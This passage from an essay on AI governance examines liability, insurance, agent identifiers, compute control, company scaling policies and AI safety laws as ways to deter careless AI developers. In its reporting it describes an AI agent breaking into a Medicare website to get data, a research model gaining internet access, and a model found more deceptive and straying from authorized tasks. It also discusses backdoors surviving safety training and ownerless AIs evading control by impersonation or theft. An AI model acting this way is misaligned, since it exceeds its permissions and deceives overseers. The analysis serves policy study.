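The state can also try to lower *s* by stopping the attempt before it succeeds. A majority much stronger than the AI might manage this. But it would succeed through defense rather than the threat of a fine, so the survival of ethical firms under courts and regulators is weak evidence that such a defense would work.

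Companies have sometimes become almost too important to punish. In 2013 Eric Holder, then the American attorney general, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were hard to prosecute, because charges might damage the economy. The state needed the banks, which was enough to weaken the threat of prosecution even though they had not overpowered the state. It could still fine them and change the rules they operated under.

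Governments could also become dependent on AI more directly. *Superintelligence and Law*, an article forthcoming in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, predicts that AI agents will write, interpret and administer the law as well as be subject to it. A regulator might then use one AI to inspect another. If both were copies of the same model, the inspector might miss the same faults or even share the offender's goals. Using models from different developers would reduce that risk, but the state would still depend on AI if its officials could no longer do the work themselves.

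### Identities for AI agents

In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running AI system an identifier to make AI agents easier to trace. People and businesses dealing with a system could use its identifier to find out what kind of system it was and who was responsible for it. The identifier could also link to a record of earlier incidents.

Identifiers would mainly help with agents that companies run. A harmed business would know whom to sue, and a company could not disown its agent so easily. But an identifier would not reveal that anything was wrong. If OpenAI's agent had presented one to the Medicare site, Services Australia could have found out sooner whose agent it was, but only after noticing the breach.

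Websites and banks could turn away an AI without a valid identifier, but an AI without an owner might steal one, persuade a person to act for it or pretend to be human. Websites would have to ask human visitors to prove who they were to stop AIs from posing as them, and people would lose much of their privacy as a result. An AI that could resist the state could also take what others refused to sell it.

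### Developer liability and insurance

Liability applies to companies and, through them, to the AI agents they run. Its main weakness is the judgment-proof problem, which is that a company can't pay damages greater than its assets. Shavell considers several ways to reduce this problem.

A government could make risky firms buy insurance. Suppose the owner with $30,000 must insure against the full $100,000, and a fair premium is $15,000 if she skips her safety checks and $5,000 if she does them. If the insurer can see whether she does the checks, they save her $10,000 for $4,000 worth of time, so she does them. If the insurer can't see, her premium is the same either way, and with nothing else at risk she has no financial reason to take any care. Compulsory insurance would then make her more careless than she was without it. The premium would at least force her to pay for the risk she creates,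 which might persuade her to leave the business.

An AI insurer could check whether a company tests its models, limits their access to the internet and monitors them. It would find it harder to tell whether a model was aligned, since even general safety training left most of Canale's backdoors in place. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve a company's precautions than a model's hidden goals. Insurers could reward companies for letting in independent inspectors, but the inspectors would find it just as hard to tell whether a model was aligned.

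A government could also exclude firms that have too little money to pay for accidents. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell warns that this may keep out some firms that ought to be in business. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has accidents so rarely that the expected harm is only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would shut out an owner who could easily pay for the expected harm. A high requirement would favor the largest AI companies and still be far too low to cover a catastrophe.

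The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested a way to make developers pay for risking disasters so large that no company could cover the damage and the courts might not survive. When a smaller accident shows that a developer took such a risk, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that could have happened. Suppose an accident does $1 million of harm, but the developer's conduct also created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million, so the court might order the developer to pay $101 million, which a large company could afford. After the Medicare breach, a court that counted only the actual damage could have charged OpenAI little, while a court that followed Weil would also consider what else the same agent might have done.

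His proposal depends on early accidents that are serious enough to bring to court but not catastrophic. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a company's lawyers would dispute the estimate. If the first serious accident were the disaster itself, the company would never have to pay.

Liability does not deter an AI without an owner, though it can make such AIs rarer by giving developers a reason to contain their models. It is less useful for open models, because a developer can't control what strangers do with a model they have downloaded. Liability would mostly influence whether the developer released the model at all.

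### Legal duties on AIs themselves

Another proposal is to make AIs, as well as their owners, answerable to the law. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) compares two uses of law to an umpire, who would penalize an AI system for behaving badly, and a coach, who would show it how to behave. Developers could use law in the second way by training AIs on statutes and court decisions.

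In Boeglin's example, a well-coached assistant booking a hotel room would not hack the hotel's system to get a cheaper rate, even if its user wouldn't mind. OpenAI's agent, by contrast, broke into a website to research medical spending. An agent that treated the law as a limit on how it did its job would have reported that it could not get the data.

Like other forms of legal alignment, coaching affects only AIs whose training has worked, and an AI that has escaped its developer has probably broken the law to do so. Boeglin also expects critics to object that the law is flawed and incomplete.

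Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that the law could place duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. Even if nobody punished agents for breaking these duties, regulators could use them as a standard for testing agents before companies put them to work. The duties would deter an AI only if it had something to lose, which the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would provide. Those rights might work on an AI without an owner if it preferred living within the law to hiding, but not on one powerful enough to ignore the courts.

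### Control of computing power

In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that controlling computing power is a good way to control AI, because large data centers are hard to hide and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. A government could require data centers to check who their customers are and to shut down any AI that nobody takes responsibility for.

Of these proposals, this one does the most to address an AI without an owner. A shutdown works even if the AI has no money and does not care about punishment. It could also deter an AI that did care, since the AI would need computing power for almost anything else it wanted. Companies that ran their agents carelessly could also lose access to computing power, which would often hurt them more than a fine.

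The control would be weakest over small systems. The cheap open models that attackers already use need far less hardware than the strongest models, and an AI could spread copies of itself across many ordinary computers. Better software also keeps reducing the hardware needed for the same level of ability, so a government that watched only the largest data centers would miss more systems each year.

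This control would also fail against an AI that could defend its own chips and power supply. The state could use it only before the AI became that strong, and people would have to keep the means of using it. If a data center's operator let AI agents run the building, someone would still need to be able to cut the electricity by hand.

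## Who polices AI companies that cut safety costs

AI companies already compete under roughly the conditions that put ethical firms at a disadvantage. Safety work takes time and money, rivals could skip much of it, and few laws punish those that do. The most direct test we have is therefore whether the careful companies keep their standards, but this tests firms run by people, not yet AI systems competing with one another.

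### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk "below acceptable levels", a phrase it kept in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Each level of ability required its own safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before those safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

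Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version greatly widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

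Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to Shleifer's account of how competition spreads bad practices, except that his owners give way after a rival has undercut them, while Anthropic wrote that the situation it described had not yet arisen but looked likely.

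Competition was only part of the reason, and a company with no competitors would have faced the other problems too. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out to be hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. The research organization RAND considers its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible", and expects that meeting it would take help from national security agencies.

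Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do, and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. The stronger measures became recommendations for the whole industry. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic started with a high standard and could lower it if rivals didn't match it. Now it starts with a lower standard and raises it only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

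Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, the company gave up less in February than it seemed to, but only because the original standard was weaker than it looked. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the risk reports.

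### The three competitor clauses

The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Its Appendix A contains three competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises to keep a standard only if rivals keep it too or only while the company is ahead. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which for now mostly means models that can greatly speed up AI research.

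| Scenario | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
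| General upleveling | A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The promise to delay holds only while the company is in the lead, which fits Christiano's view that a company can bear an alignment tax roughly as large as its lead.

None of the scenarios covers a close race against a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with highly capable models, and three of them are careful. Anthropic has no clear lead, so it doesn't have to delay for that reason. One competitor can't show that its model is safe, so Anthropic doesn't have to match the three that can, unless a measure would be easy to copy. One careless company is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay, just as a single profit-seeking firm can start Dewatripont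 and Tirole's race to the ethical bottom. The problem gets worse with more competitors. If each of five competitors independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all five can is only about 33%.

Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in its current policy it adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Every company is free to pause, so these statements add little that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

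The company also decides when its models count as highly capable. One way to reach the threshold is for AI to help double the pace of progress. If progress normally multiplied a model's effective computing power by 9 each year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81, because two years of progress would fit into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock market filing on November 10 that it had met this threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

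Outsiders thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold sooner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, argued from the public evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed it.

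METR had far more access than most outsiders get, but it could not publish much of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. So competition can make misconduct harder to detect as well as more tempting, because it gives a company good commercial reasons to hide the evidence the public would need to check its claims.

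### OpenAI's rule for risky rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised not to meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may change.

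Anthropic's clauses specify when it must do more, while OpenAI's allows it to do less in some circumstances. In a close race with a careless rival, OpenAI's rule is stricter in one respect, because it requires OpenAI to stay above the rival's level. That minimum could still be low. If OpenAI blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 50%, OpenAI could in principle drop to 55% if it judged that overall risk would hardly change. The more dangerous the rival's model already was, the easier that would be to argue.

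Both companies wrote their own rules and judge for themselves whether the conditions apply. A customer or a regulator would struggle to prove that either had judged wrongly.

### Pauses that no AI law required

Despite these escape clauses, both companies slowed down in 2026. After its pause in August, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

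This is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up time for safety, but the losses were limited. OpenAI has described the August pause as lasting two weeks and covering only some of its training, so the two pauses together took up about 7% of a year. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's permanent monitoring costs will be a harder test of its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

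No American AI law directly required OpenAI to stop, but the company had other reasons to. News of the Medicare breach was coming out, and a company that kept running models it knew could reach the internet would struggle to convince a court that it had been careful. California law may have added some pressure, because it requires companies to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI may also have been worried about its models. We can't separate these motives from the outside, but in both pauses OpenAI was responding to a failure it could see, and a hidden fault might not have led to a pause.

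Anthropic's delay is more impressive in that it did not follow an incident. On November 30 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his argument that six weeks is substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

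Anthropic was under pressure too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had also declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei said the company was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

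Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day despite the delay. But one day's price change is weak evidence of what investors think about safety, especially since rumors of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a kind of private enforcement by job candidates. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and believes it works best if Anthropic is the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if even Anthropic's standards are far too low, pulling other companies up to them is not worth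 making everybody race faster. The mechanism also depends on what candidates can see, and although they know more than customers do, they can't inspect a model's hidden goals either.

Amodei wants AI companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Without a rule that binds its rivals, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter of that time. This gives a rough measure of how far a company will go alone.

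### What AI safety laws require

Several governments have turned parts of these voluntary policies into law. Williams and Freund point out that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for all three laws below. This is some evidence for a race to the top, since a standard that one company adopted voluntarily in 2023 became a partial legal minimum for its rivals.

| Law | Main requirements for the largest developers | Maximum fine | In force |
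|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, secure them, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Obligations since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

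The American fines are tiny compared with what these companies earn. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Suppose it could make an extra $100 million by skipping two weeks of safety tests. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it, even if the fine were certain. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion, so skipping the tests would be unprofitable if the chance of that fine were above about 7%. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it, which may deter companies more than a fine.

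Another weakness of SB 53 is that companies write much of the standard themselves. California can punish a developer that breaks its own published framework, but the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with such laws, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate SB 53.

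Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. New York's has not taken effect, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only four months ago. In California, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written, and a company that writes its own framework can avoid similar disputes by making the requirements clearer and weaker.

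### Washington's voluntary rules and sudden orders

The federal government has done more in practice than it has asked for in public. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require a license. Amodei argued that testing should be mandatory for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

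On June 12, two days after that report, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic returned them to the market on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal news site, called the result a licensing system in practice.

A forced withdrawal can cost a company far more than a fine. If two models brought in $20 billion a year, withdrawing them for 19 days would cost about $1 billion in sales, a thousand times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. The US government can therefore punish an AI company severely when it wants to, but companies can't easily tell how to avoid the punishment. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported.

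This matters because enforcement helps an ethical firm only if it falls more heavily on the firm's careless rivals. The earlier formula for an ethical firm's handicap, *c* − *pF*, assumed that enforcers never punish the ethical firm by mistake. If they sometimes do, the handicap is

*c* − (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₑ)*F*,

where *p*ᵤ is the chance that they punish the unethical rival and *p*ₑ is the chance that they punish the ethical firm. Suppose that safety work costs $50 million and a forced withdrawal costs $1 billion. If the government withdraws 10% of careless companies' models and 2% of careful companies' models, the careful company comes out $30 million ahead. If it withdraws 10% of both, the careful company is $50 million behind, exactly as if nobody enforced anything.

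The White House took a softer approach in September. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a two-page accord with Trump on what he now calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of oversight. Companies that train and release frontier models should monitor them, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump said the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

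The accord is stricter than the chemical industry's Responsible Care code was in its early years, because it includes outside auditors. But it isn't legally binding, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment. The auditors might not help much if companies chose and paid them, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

Williams and Freund argued in March that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective action, it should push harder for laws that bind everyone. Amodei's November essay partly does this. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies, and to limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes.

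### When the state penalizes the stricter company

A government can also make an ethical firm's disadvantage worse. In the example above, if the government withdrew 10% of careful companies' models but only 5% of careless companies' models, the careful company would be $100 million behind instead of $50 million.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department may be a case of this. Anthropic did not allow the department to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement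 with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

If the department had only canceled its contract, that would have been ordinary competition, because a customer that dislikes a product's limits can buy something else. But the supply chain label also pressured defense contractors to stop using Claude, which makes it look like a penalty for keeping a standard.

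The example calls for caution because the standard concerned how people could use the AI, not whether the AI was aligned, so the government was not punishing Anthropic for alignment work. It is also unclear how much stricter Anthropic was, since OpenAI said that its own agreement ruled out similar uses. The penalty didn't stop Anthropic from growing quickly enough to hold a record stock market listing in November. Still, a smaller company that depended on government contracts might have given in, and other companies could see the penalty for refusing.

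The Commerce Department's action in June is harder to classify. A government may reasonably want to hold back the most capable models, even when a careful company makes them. But if companies came to believe that careful developers were as likely as careless ones to lose their models, that would still discourage safety work.

### No enforcer above the United States and China

National laws leave the same problem between countries. If the United States made its companies slow down, Chinese companies could keep their pace, and no authority can punish both countries. The EU can fine American and Chinese companies that sell AI in Europe, but it can't stop either government from building a model for its own use. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that countries harmonize their rules, including how much evidence of safety they require, to avoid a race to the bottom.

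Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead. The United States could therefore delay several times before using up its lead, but after that it would need China to slow down as well.

Export controls on advanced chips are one way to slow China down, and Amodei supports them. They could allow more time for safety work. But unlike a fine, they deny a Chinese company the chips whether it is careful or not, so they give it no reason to become more careful. In the formula, *p*ᵤ and *p*ₑ are equal. An agreement that offered something in return for verified safety measures would create such a reason, though each country would have to let the other check.

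In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. One country could use it to warn the other that it had lost control of a model. But the hotline would not penalize anyone for the carelessness that led to the accident, and either government could decide not to call.

### Limits that companies would set for one another

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

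Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4. A better model might give it one in three, for a perplexity of 3. In general, for a text of *N* words (or pieces of words) to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₙ, with *n* = *N*, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

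The measure is cheap to calculate and it improves fairly smoothly as models grow, which makes it tempting as a speed limit.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous, much as New York's mechanics could clear a car's computer before the test without fixing the fault.

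Even with a better measure, somebody would have to check the results, because each company would be testing models that nobody outside had seen and would gain by reporting that those models were still below the limit. Outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees could do this if they could publish enough of what they found. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also need permission under antitrust law.

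The companies would also need a way to punish cheats. The New York diamond dealers could suspend a member who broke the rules, and he would lose much of his trade. AI companies don't depend on one another like this. If one of them passed a limit without adequate safeguards, the others could criticize it in public or pass the limit themselves, which it might have expected them to do anyway. Amodei wants governments to block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. An American law like this would penalize American companies that broke the agreement, but a Chinese company training a model at home could still ignore it.
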